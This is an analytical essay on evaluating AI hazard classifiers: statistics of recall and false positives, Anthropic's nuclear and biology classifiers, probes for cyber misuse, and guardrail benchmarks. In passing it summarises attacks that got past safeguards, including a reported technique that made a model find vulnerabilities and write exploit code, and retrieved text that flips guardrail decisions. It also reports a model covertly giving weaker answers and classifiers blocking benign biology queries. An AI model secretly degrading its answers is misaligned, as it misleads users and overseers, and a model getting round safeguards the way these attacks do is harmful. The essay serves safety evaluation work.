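These ranges assume that the prompts were independent, but they probably weren't. Anthropic generated hundreds of them from the NNSA's examples and doesn't say how many examples there were. A classifier that misses one prompt is likely to miss close variations on it too, so a batch of variations adds less information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

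Suppose each example produced ten test prompts, and results for prompts from the same example had a correlation of 0.3 (both figures are invented). Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, which is 3.7. The 231 harmful prompts would then be worth about 62 independent ones, and the interval for recall would widen to roughly 86–98%. Some widening is likely whenever several prompts are made from the same example.

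### Refining against the test

A confidence interval is also valid only if the developer finished the classifier before seeing the test. Anthropic says it repeatedly tested the classifier, received the NNSA's comments and refined its approach. If the published results come from prompts Anthropic had already used to make those refinements, they are probably too high.

Part of the problem is that picking the best-scoring version of a classifier inflates its measured recall. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true recall of 92%, on the same 231 harmful prompts. Their measured recalls will vary by chance, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 94.7% on average, close to the recall Anthropic reported. In practice, versions of one classifier tend to miss the same prompts, so selection would raise the score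 by less.

Correcting individual mistakes could have a bigger effect. Suppose an early version missed 24 of the 231 harmful prompts, for a recall of 89.6%, and the developer studied those misses and fixed half of them. Recall on the same test would rise to 94.8%, regardless of how well the fixes worked on other prompts. Recall on new prompts would rise by about as much if the fixes covered general types of query, but it would stay near 89.6% if they covered little more than the wording of those twelve prompts.

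The absence of false positives may be partly due to this too. Anthropic says it repeated the cycle to improve precision. It may be using the word loosely, to mean that the classifier became more exact. But if it means the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which is the technical sense, then the refinements were meant to remove false alarms. A developer who keeps removing the false alarms found in one set of prompts will eventually have none left on that set. In that case the rule of three would not apply, because it assumes that the 85 benign prompts were new to the classifier.

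It is far from certain that this happened. Anthropic describes generating prompts as the first step of the cycle, so it may have written new prompts each time it repeated the cycle. The last round would then have been a fair test of the version that went into it. Axios writes that Anthropic used the prompts to "train and test" the classifier, which could mean that the same prompts were used for both, but this is weak evidence because Axios confuses the prompts with the NNSA's list of indicators in the same sentence. The twelve remaining misses also suggest that Anthropic did not just adjust the classifier until the errors went away.

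Anthropic could resolve this by stating whether the final prompts were used in any earlier round. The usual safeguard is to set aside some prompts at the start and use them only once, after the last change. The NNSA could have kept those prompts to itself, so that Anthropic could not refine the classifier against them even by accident.

### The classifier on live traffic

By the time it published these results, Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The share of harmful conversations the classifier catches depends on that percentage as much as on its recall. If it ran on a random fifth of all conversations and caught 94.8% of the harmful ones among them, it would catch about 19% of all harmful conversations on Claude.

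Anthropic says the classifier performed well on this traffic, even though real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts. It offers one piece of evidence about false alarms and one about detection.

The false alarms were the conversations mentioned earlier about Middle East news that had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic then used what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which another system reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, this system correctly identified the false alarms as discussions of current events.

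These mistakes are consistent with the test's finding of no false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 1,000 would flag none of 85 benign prompts 92% of the time, but would still raise false alarms regularly when screening large numbers of conversations. The mistakes do suggest, though, that the benign prompts left out some kinds of question. The NNSA's indicators were meant to separate weapons work from talk of energy, medicine and policy. A worried question about whether a country at war could build a bomb uses much more weapons vocabulary than a question about reactor coolant. If the test contained no questions of that kind, its 3.5% upper limit on the false positive rate doesn't apply to them.

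The second review can only remove flags, so it can't recover harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and it may wrongly clear some that the classifier caught. If it correctly kept 95% of the harmful conversations it received, the two steps together would have a recall of 0.948 × 0.95, or about 90%. Anthropic says the combination is more precise, which is reasonable given the Middle East example, but the 94.8% figure is the recall of the classifier alone.

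The evidence for detection comes from Anthropic's own red teamers. Some were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the nuclear classifier was active, and it flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. This is better evidence than a staged demonstration because they couldn't have chosen prompts to suit the classifier or to avoid it.

Anthropic doesn't say how many nuclear prompts the red teamers sent or how many the classifier missed. Its description would fit 19 detections out of 20, which would roughly match the recall in the test, but also 19 out of 200, which would be very poor recall. Counting would have been easy, because red teamers know which of their own prompts were meant to be harmful. The count would have covered only prompts that Anthropic's staff thought to write, but it would have measured recall outside the synthetic test.

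The Middle East example has no denominator either. Anthropic doesn't give the number of false flags, the number of benign nuclear conversations the classifier screened, or the share of all its flags that were correct. The live results show that the classifier can detect deliberately concerning prompts in real use and that it sometimes flags harmless conversations about the news, but they don't narrow the range for recall or the false positive rate.

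### Since the announcement

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme on nuclear and radiological risks that covers threats, evaluations and ways of reducing the risk. A spokesperson for Anthropic told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Those companies would have to measure recall again, because the 94.8% describes one trained classifier at one threshold, and a classifier that another company trained from the same indicators could have a higher or lower recall.

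The partnership with the government has since become less certain. When Anthropic announced a broader research partnership with the Energy Department, it listed the classifier among past projects, which suggests that joint development had ended, but not that Anthropic had stopped using the classifier. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, O'Brien and Toropin of the Associated Press reported. The order followed a dispute over military use of Claude, in which Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

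An NNSA spokesperson quoted by Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The order concerned what agencies use, but the NNSA's role with the classifier was to help Anthropic, so it isn't obvious that the order covers that work. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it can't easily replace a partner with classified knowledge that can update the indicators and check the labels in a new test.

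The preliminary test from 2025 still appears to be the only one with published figures for this classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has sections on chemical and biological risks and on cyberattacks, but its table of contents lists none on nuclear weapons. A new test would be useful, because Anthropic has released several generations of more capable models since August 2025.

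## Which harmful queries should the test set contain?

The nuclear classifier's recall of 94.8% comes from synthetic prompts meant to be clear examples of harm. Recall is an average over the harmful queries the tester chose, so a different set could have given a very different figure for the same classifier at the same threshold.

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of blatant queries, which state a harmful purpose outright, and 60% of disguised ones, which look like ordinary professional questions. Its measured recall then depends on the mix:

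| Blatant share of the harmful queries | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 63.9% |

Someone who sees only "95%" can't distinguish this classifier, which misses two in five disguised queries, from one that catches 95% of both kinds.

### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers ran into this problem with diagnostic tests, many of which looked promising at first but later proved worthless. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of studies to find out why. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, they warned of what is called spectrum bias, where a test looks better than it is because researchers tried it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people.

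The spectrum effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. A doctor diagnoses diabetes when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and a slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to that cut-off. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test. It would do well at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or there to accompany someone who is. It would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. In another of their hypothetical examples, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% among patients from a hospital clinic and 72% among patients from the general population.

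Harmfulness is also a matter of degree. Testers usually build a hazard test set by collecting harmful queries from one place and benign ones from another, which makes spectrum bias likely. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that medical studies designed this way tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. Doctors can avoid the problem by testing everyone who comes in and finding out afterwards who was ill. That is much harder for a hazard classifier, because a tester might have to read a huge number of conversations to find a few harmful ones.

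A test set of unusually hard queries can also bias measured recall downward. OpenAI tested the reasoning model in ChatGPT agent on deliberately hard cases, so the 83.8% recall it measured may be lower than the model's recall on typical harmful queries.

### Where the queries come from

Each source of harmful queries biases the test set in a different way. Synthetic queries take little effort to produce and can cover every line of a policy, but they tend to state the harm clearly and resemble each other. Experts know which questions would help someone build a weapon, but they write slowly, so expert-written sets such as BioTIER tend to be small. Recall measured on red teamers' queries depends on how skilled the red teamers are and which system they practised on.

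Harmful queries from real traffic have the most realistic wording. But testers often find them by looking through what a classifier has already flagged, so the test set leaves out the queries the classifier missed. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, which Kohn, Carpenter and Newman describe in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

Reflection AI's classifier for cyber misuse shows how much the source of the harmful queries can matter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The probe monitors Beam while it works as an agent and runs tools over many steps. Alfano and colleagues set a strict threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of benign conversations, and a looser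 one, meant to flag at most 5%.

| Source of the conversations | Recall, strict threshold | Recall, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from automated red teaming | 92.1% | 97.8% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 93.2% | 98.1% |

Recall at the strict threshold is 19 points lower on deployment data than on synthetic data, but the gap is only five points at the looser threshold. This suggests that many of the harmful deployment conversations scored just below the strict threshold. A general shortage of deployment conversations in the training data is unlikely to explain the gap, because they outnumbered synthetic ones, although harmful ones may have been scarce. Recall at the strict threshold was 80.2% over all four sources, but Reflection AI would have reported 92.1% if it had tested only on its synthetic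 conversations.

The probe also did worse on harmful queries from outside its own test set. At the looser threshold, it caught 94.7% of the harmful user requests in that set, but 78.7% of 1,000 isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark from Meta.

### Length, turns and surrounding text

A test set of short, single questions can hide an almost total failure on long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found such a failure when they built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

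One evaluation used five sets of attacks and reported an error rate for each. The first contains short requests that cybersecurity experts selected and labelled. The second contains conversations that become harmful over several turns, and the third combines harmful requests with very large amounts of ordinary program code. The last two contain requests reworded to get past safeguards. The evaluation also used four benign sets, which include short questions about security, multi-turn conversations that never become harmful, and long prompts full of code.

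The benign sets show how many false positives come with high recall. One probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

Developers normally choose a threshold on a validation set, separate from the training and test data. If the validation set closely resembles the test set, the threshold will suit the test better than it suits real use. Kramár and colleagues therefore deliberately made the two different. The ordinary traffic in the validation set includes only prompts unrelated to coding, while that in the test set is all coding prompts. The validation set also has no long or multi-turn attacks, and no prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This makes the test harder than one drawn from the same pool, and probably more realistic, since users will send prompts the developer didn't anticipate.

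| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe chosen for further study | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens (words or parts of words). A 100-token request makes up about a hundredth of one percent of a 900,000-token prompt, so it has almost no effect on the average. The chosen probe instead takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It learned to do this without any long prompts in its training data.

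In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe missed 1.4 percentage points more of the short attacks than the chosen probe did, but 29 times as many of the long ones. If they had tested only on short attacks, they would have had little reason to prefer the chosen probe.

At a single threshold, the chosen probe's recall across the five attack sets was lowest (57.5%) on requests that a language model had reworded for this study and highest (97.6%) on requests reworded by publicly known methods. It caught 91.4% of the plain short attacks, so some reworded requests were easier to catch than plain ones. This would have been hard to guess from reading the prompts, so testers need to measure difficulty instead of assuming that a disguised query is a hard one. None of these figures account for a user who keeps retrying after a block.

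Surrounding text can change a classifier's decision even when the prompt is fairly short. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries, as a chatbot with a search tool might. Averaged across five classifiers, this changed the decision on 10.9% of the queries, and 72% of the changes were from correct to incorrect. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected, changing its decision on 24% of the queries, nearly always for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, so length alone doesn't explain it. A company whose chatbot searches the web should therefore include queries with retrieved text in its test set.

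### Familiar and disguised queries

Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers may have trained their classifiers on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

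These figures are accuracies, which can depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. More than a third of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. But recall can be estimated from Young's other figures. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767, and labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most ten of those 49 were benign, so between 39 and 49 were harmful. Recall was therefore 29–36% on the 135 new harmful prompts and about 90% on the 800 public ones. This gap is about as large as the gap in accuracy, so the different mixes don't explain the gap in accuracy.

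Qwen3Guard may have had higher recall on the public prompts because it saw them in training, or because the new prompts are harder. Young describes the public prompts as explicit and wrote the new ones to look like legitimate requests. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. Testing new prompts that are as blatant as the public ones could separate the two explanations. If recall stayed near 90% on those, disguise would be the more likely cause of the difference.

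Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, and treats a small gap between accuracy on the new prompts and on the others as the sign of this. The gap is a poor measure because a classifier that does equally badly on both groups has no gap. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but its accuracy was 56.2% on the other prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Accuracy on the new prompts is also a poor measure, because 135 of the 145 are harmful and a classifier that flagged everything would score 93%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, 51.0%, but it flagged 36% of the benign prompts in the whole test. Recall on new prompts, reported with a false positive rate, would be more useful than either measure.

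All of Young's prompts are single-turn and in English. Young cites earlier studies in which classifiers of this kind did worse in other languages, so recall in English may be a poor guide to recall in Arabic or Chinese.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical queries. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with medical backgrounds removed those that were implausible, low-risk or too explicit and rewrote the rest. The queries are split evenly across ten subtopics, including drug interactions and chemical and biological weapons. They have three levels of disguise, from direct requests to ones that resemble professional questions, and about 40% are at the highest level.

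Llama-Guard-3-1B, which Young also tested, caught 98.6% of the queries. Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught 98.5%, though the count printed beside that figure, 1,044 of 1,100, is 94.9%. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.0%. It also flagged at most 0.2% of benign medical questions, compared with roughly 7% for Llama Guard, so some of the difference in recall is probably because OpenAI's service has a higher threshold for flagging.

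Li and colleagues attribute the OpenAI service's misses particularly to the most disguised queries. They don't report recall for each level of disguise, but the service missed 594 queries, and only about 440 queries in the test set were at the highest level. It therefore missed at least 154 of the 660 less disguised ones, a recall of at most 77%, so disguise can't fully explain the misses. Some of the queries may also not violate OpenAI's policy for the service. Llama Guard missed only 15 queries in total. Even if all 15 were at the highest level, it caught about 97% of the queries there.

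A company choosing between these classifiers could draw opposite conclusions from the two studies. In Young's test, Llama Guard caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and ShieldGemma 44.9%, compared with about 98% for both in the medical benchmark. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers ran the classifiers. When Young tried seven versions of the instructions given to ShieldGemma, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. But the queries probably account for much of ShieldGemma's 54-point difference in recall.

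### Who decides what is harmful?

A doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with a more reliable test, such as a biopsy. Begg and McNeil (1988) point out in *Assessment of radiologic tests* that measured accuracy can be biased when no such test is available. Queries have no equivalent of a biopsy, so the correct label is someone's judgement of what the policy says.

Experts disagree most about dual-use queries. Two virologists may agree on the science behind a question but not on whether the answer would help an attacker more than a vaccine maker. BioTIER dealt with this by keeping only prompts on which its reviewers reached consensus. This makes the labels more credible, but it probably also removes some of the prompts that are hardest for a classifier.

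Agreement between labellers doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. Young reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the labels on the new prompts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. But one of Young's examples of hidden harm asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Many security staff would call that question benign, yet a classifier that allowed it would be marked as having missed a harmful query.

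Errors like this lower measured recall. If a share e of the queries labelled harmful are really benign, and the classifier flags those at its usual false positive rate, then:

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × false positive rate

If 5% of the queries labelled harmful are actually benign, a classifier with a true recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% will have a measured recall of 90.4%. A perfect classifier would score only 95%. In practice, the mislabelled queries are likely to be benign queries that resemble harmful ones, which classifiers flag more often than other benign queries, so the first classifier's measured recall would drop a little less.

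The opposite error, labelling harmful queries as benign, can make recall look too high. Suppose a set has 1,000 harmful queries, 800 blatant and 200 disguised, and the classifier catches 99% of the blatant ones and 60% of the disguised ones. It catches 912, so its true recall is 91.2%. Now suppose the labeller mistakes 80 of the disguised queries for benign, which removes them from the recall calculation. If the 80 are a random selection, the classifier will have caught about 48 of them, and measured recall is 864 out of 920, or 93.9%. If they are the 80 disguised queries the classifier missed, measured recall is 912 out of 920, or 99.1%.

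Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned in a 1978 review that a test may look better than it is unless researchers establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result. For a hazard classifier, this independence is hardest to achieve when an AI system supplies the labels, particularly if the developer also trained the classifier on labels from the same system.

### AI judges and unclear cases

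Alfano and colleagues trained Reflection AI's cyber probe entirely on labels from a language model, and used the same procedure to label the test set. The language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk by working through a fixed series of questions about the policy. At the looser threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the 25,004 chunks labelled harmful. This figure measures how well a small classifier reproduces the labels of a slower and more expensive one. Any type of harm that the language model consistently misses would be absent from both the training labels and the recall figure.

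Some evidence suggests that the judge did overlook harm. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign in conversations that were harmful elsewhere, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign conversations. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks from the harmful conversations and thought many were harmful. They left the labels and the published results unchanged.

That was the right decision, because correcting only those labels would have favoured the probe. The probe had flagged every chunk they read, so each correction would have turned a false positive into a true positive. Harmful chunks that both the judge and the probe missed would still have been labelled benign. About 81,700 chunks in the test set were labelled benign and not flagged. If 1% of these were harmful, that would add about 817 misses and lower recall from 93.1% to 90.2%. Reading a random sample of these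 chunks would give an estimate of how many are harmful.

The judge also left some chunks unlabelled. When an answer was uncertain, the judge could follow more than one path through the questions, and it labelled a chunk only if every path led to the same result. The unlabelled chunks were left out of training, which is reasonable because wrong labels could make the probe less accurate. They were also left out of the test, so the 93.1% applies only to chunks on which the judge reached a clear result.

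In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference this kind of omission can make to results for COVID antibody tests. Using 856 blood samples from a survey of residents of a German county, they compared several commercial and laboratory tests with a reference method that measured how strongly each sample neutralised the virus. When they removed the 241 samples with middling values and repeated the calculation, one test's sensitivity rose by nearly ten percentage points, from 85.3%, and another's rose by about seven points to 100%. The results now closely matched the manufacturers' own figures.

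An evaluation could easily report recall both with and without the unclear queries. Suppose a classifier catches 930 of 1,000 clearly harmful queries and flags 90 of 200 unclear ones. Its recall is 93% without the unclear queries and 85% if they all count as harmful. Publishing both figures would show how much recall depends on queries that the labellers couldn't classify.

### Leakage between training and test data

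Leakage occurs when the training data contains the test queries or close copies of them. Recall then partly measures memorization. Exact copies are easy to remove, but variations on the same example are harder to spot. Suppose a developer writes ten variations of each example and randomly assigns 80% of all the queries to training. For any query in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine variations is in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

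The solution is to keep all variations of an example in the same set, either training or test. Alfano and colleagues did this with related conversations, so none of the 3,619 groups in their test set also appears in training. The two sets still resemble each other because the same automated system generated the synthetic conversations in both, and a probe can learn that system's style. Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk for ordinary traffic by taking training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another.

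Picking the version of a classifier with the best test score is a subtler form of leakage, and it may have inflated the nuclear classifier's recall. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each type of probe from different random starting points and used the validation set to choose among them instead. The version that scored best on the test set was often much better than the one they chose, so the inflation could have been large.

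Keeping the test prompts private prevents other developers from training on them. It also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, which matters when the labels are as debatable as some of Young's. Publishing a random sample of the prompts and excluding it from later tests would let outsiders check some of the labels.

### Recall by severity and subtopic

A single recall figure gives every miss equal weight, whether the query could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon or to something much less serious. MedHarm labels 451 of its queries critical, 450 high-risk, 162 medium-risk and 37 low-risk. The OpenAI service caught 506 of the 1,100, a total that is consistent with catching all 451 critical queries or none of them.

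Usher-Smith and colleagues cite the STARD guidelines for studies of medical tests, which recommend reporting how severe the patients' disease was and how accuracy varied between subgroups. The case for reporting the equivalent information is at least as strong for hazard classifiers. Severe disease is usually easier to detect, so a medical test is likely to do better on the patients it is most important to detect. A hazard classifier may not do better on the most harmful queries, since a short technical question from an expert can be very dangerous without sounding alarming. On BioTIER, Beam refused a smaller share of the catastrophic prompts than of the dual-use ones.

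A single subtopic can also account for most of the failures, which the nuclear classifier's figures did not rule out. Li and colleagues tested chatbots as well as classifiers, and xAI's Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the medical queries. It gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries on chemical and biological weapons, which made up about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers. If weapons queries had been 1% of the benchmark instead of 10%, the overall rate would have been about 2%, even though the chatbot would have been just as unsafe on weapons.

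Measuring recall separately for each group of queries requires enough queries in each group. If recall is about 95%, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points with 37 queries and two points with 451. A tester who cares most about catastrophic queries should therefore include several hundred of them, even if that makes them far more common in the test than among harmful queries in real use. Reporting their recall separately keeps them from distorting the other figures.

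## What counts as a false positive, and which benign queries reveal it?

A false positive is a benign query that the classifier flags. The false positive rate therefore depends on how the tester decides which queries are benign, and on which benign queries go into the test.

A vaccine developer's question about growing a weakened virus may be harmless, as may a security tester's request for an exploit. But flagging the vaccine developer's question is a correct detection if the policy restricts detailed virology no matter who asks.

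Developers also deliberately flag some queries that their policy doesn't treat as dangerous. These probably benign queries form a safety margin, which developers use to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic counts these flags as false positives in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. However, its system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude the deliberate flags.

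The definition of a false positive can change the measured rate enormously. In an invented example, legitimate users send 1,000 biology queries. The policy restricts 100 of them as dual-use, another 300 fall in the safety margin, and 600 are plainly benign. The classifier flags 95 of the dual-use queries, 240 of those in the margin and 6 of the plainly benign ones.

| What counts as benign | Benign queries | Flagged | False positive rate |
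|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a legitimate user asks | 1,000 | 341 | 34% |
| Anything the policy doesn't restrict | 900 | 246 | 27% |
| Anything the developer doesn't mean to flag | 600 | 6 | 1% |

A developer could truthfully publish the 1% figure while the classifier blocks a third of legitimate users' questions. The 1% is useful for checking whether the classifier does what its developer wants. The 34% is closer to what users experience, and the 27% follows the usual definition, in which harmful content is defined by the written policy.

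In Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic says this work tends to be defensive and that it expects to allow many such requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The benign category covers debugging, installing security patches and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this work, and treats a block there as a likely false positive.

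### Why Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, at that time Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons. In the launch post, Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

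As an example of the second, Anthropic described a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialised protein models, despite having no training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a treatment or a dangerous virus.

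Anthropic blocked school biology because it didn't yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous queries from harmless ones precisely enough, and it wanted to release the model for everything else. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The launch version was therefore closer to a topic filter than to a classifier that follows a detailed policy, and Anthropic knew it would produce many false positives.

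### How a safety margin works

A safety margin compensates for a classifier's imprecision. Suppose every query has a true danger level from 0 to 100, the policy restricts queries at 50 or above, and the classifier's estimate can be off by up to 15 points. With a threshold of 50, a query with a true level of 60 may score 45 and go through. With a threshold of 35, the classifier will flag every restricted query, but it may also flag benign queries with true levels as low as 20.

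If the classifier's error were at most 5 points, a threshold of 45 would be enough, and only benign queries above 40 would be at risk of being wrongly flagged. A more precise classifier therefore lets the developer reduce false positives without losing recall. In practice, errors have no fixed limit, so a margin only makes misses less likely.

Anthropic explained its own margin in a June post about cybersecurity. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and the margin for Fable 5 is much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against people who try to get past the classifier, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only the probably benign requests in the margin.

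By Anthropic's account, the case that led to the post began when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. When Anthropic checked the report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code.

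Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Every case in the test used that one known technique, so the figure isn't the classifier's recall on harmful cybersecurity queries in general. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so many of the blocked requests may have been harmless in themselves. The block rate is good evidence that the classifier stops this technique, but only weak evidence of how well it would stop more dangerous requests.

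Anthropic said the new classifier's improvement came with more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. A rise from 1% to 1.1% of coding requests would matter little, but a rise from 1% to 5% would interrupt many programmers' work.

### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced the retrained biology classifier. In its tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means, and said that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

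The 85% is a relative fall, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate before or after. Anthropic also says the launch classifier blocked almost all biology queries. If it did so in this test, roughly 15% of biology queries still triggered a fallback after the update, though some of those flags were correct under the new rules.

The figure also suggests how imprecise the launch classifier was. Suppose it produced 100 fallbacks, of which 15 remained after the update. If the new classifier still caught every restricted query that the old one had caught, at most 15 of the 100 were restricted under the August rules, which puts the launch classifier's precision at 15% or lower.

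That calculation assumes that recall didn't fall, but a drop in flags can't show whether it did. In the following invented example, a launch classifier screens 10,000 biology queries, of which 100 are restricted. Two possible replacements each produce 85% fewer flags.

| | Launch | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted queries flagged | 100 | 98 | 15 |
| Benign queries flagged | 8,900 | 1,252 | 1,335 |
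| Total flags | 9,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Recall | 100% | 98% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 89.9% | 12.6% | 13.5% |

Replacement B is the launch classifier with 85% of its flags discarded at random, so it is no better at telling restricted queries from benign ones. It misses 85 restricted queries, while A misses two. Users could hardly tell A from B, because nearly all the flags from both are on benign queries.

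Anthropic checked that its new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, so the new classifier is unlikely to resemble replacement B. But "generally" could mean 99% or 85%, and the announcement gives no recall figure. Recall probably didn't rise, because the old classifier flagged almost everything in biology and so must already have caught nearly all the restricted queries. Anthropic could show how much recall fell, if at all, by running both versions on the same set of restricted queries and publishing both results.

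In August, Anthropic's 85% reduction referred to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September launch page for the next version, instead says that the new biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match if elementary questions had produced nearly all the fallbacks. If they had produced 80%, and professional queries continued to trigger the classifier as before, the total would have fallen by only 0.80 × 85%, or 68%.

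Total fallbacks across all topics would fall even less in a product that people seldom use for biology. If biology accounted for a tenth of a programming tool's fallbacks, removing 85% of the biology fallbacks would reduce the tool's total by 8.5%.

### Complaints, and who pays for a false positive

Users complained about the launch safeguards from the start. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. Even after the August update, one user joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Others said that benign requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

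Complaints like these can show which benign queries a classifier gets wrong, but not how often. People whose questions go through have nothing to post about, and people share funny mistakes more than dull ones. Users also can't complain about interventions they can't see. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got one of these answers by mistake might have assumed the model could do no better. After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible, Goldman reports. The apology did not cover the biology blocks, which had been visible from the start.

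Anthropic defends the biology blocks by arguing that a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, whereas help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. It also says its tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

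The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, not an unrestricted version of Fable 5. Falling back to Opus on 5% of queries was therefore better than using Opus for all of them. Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

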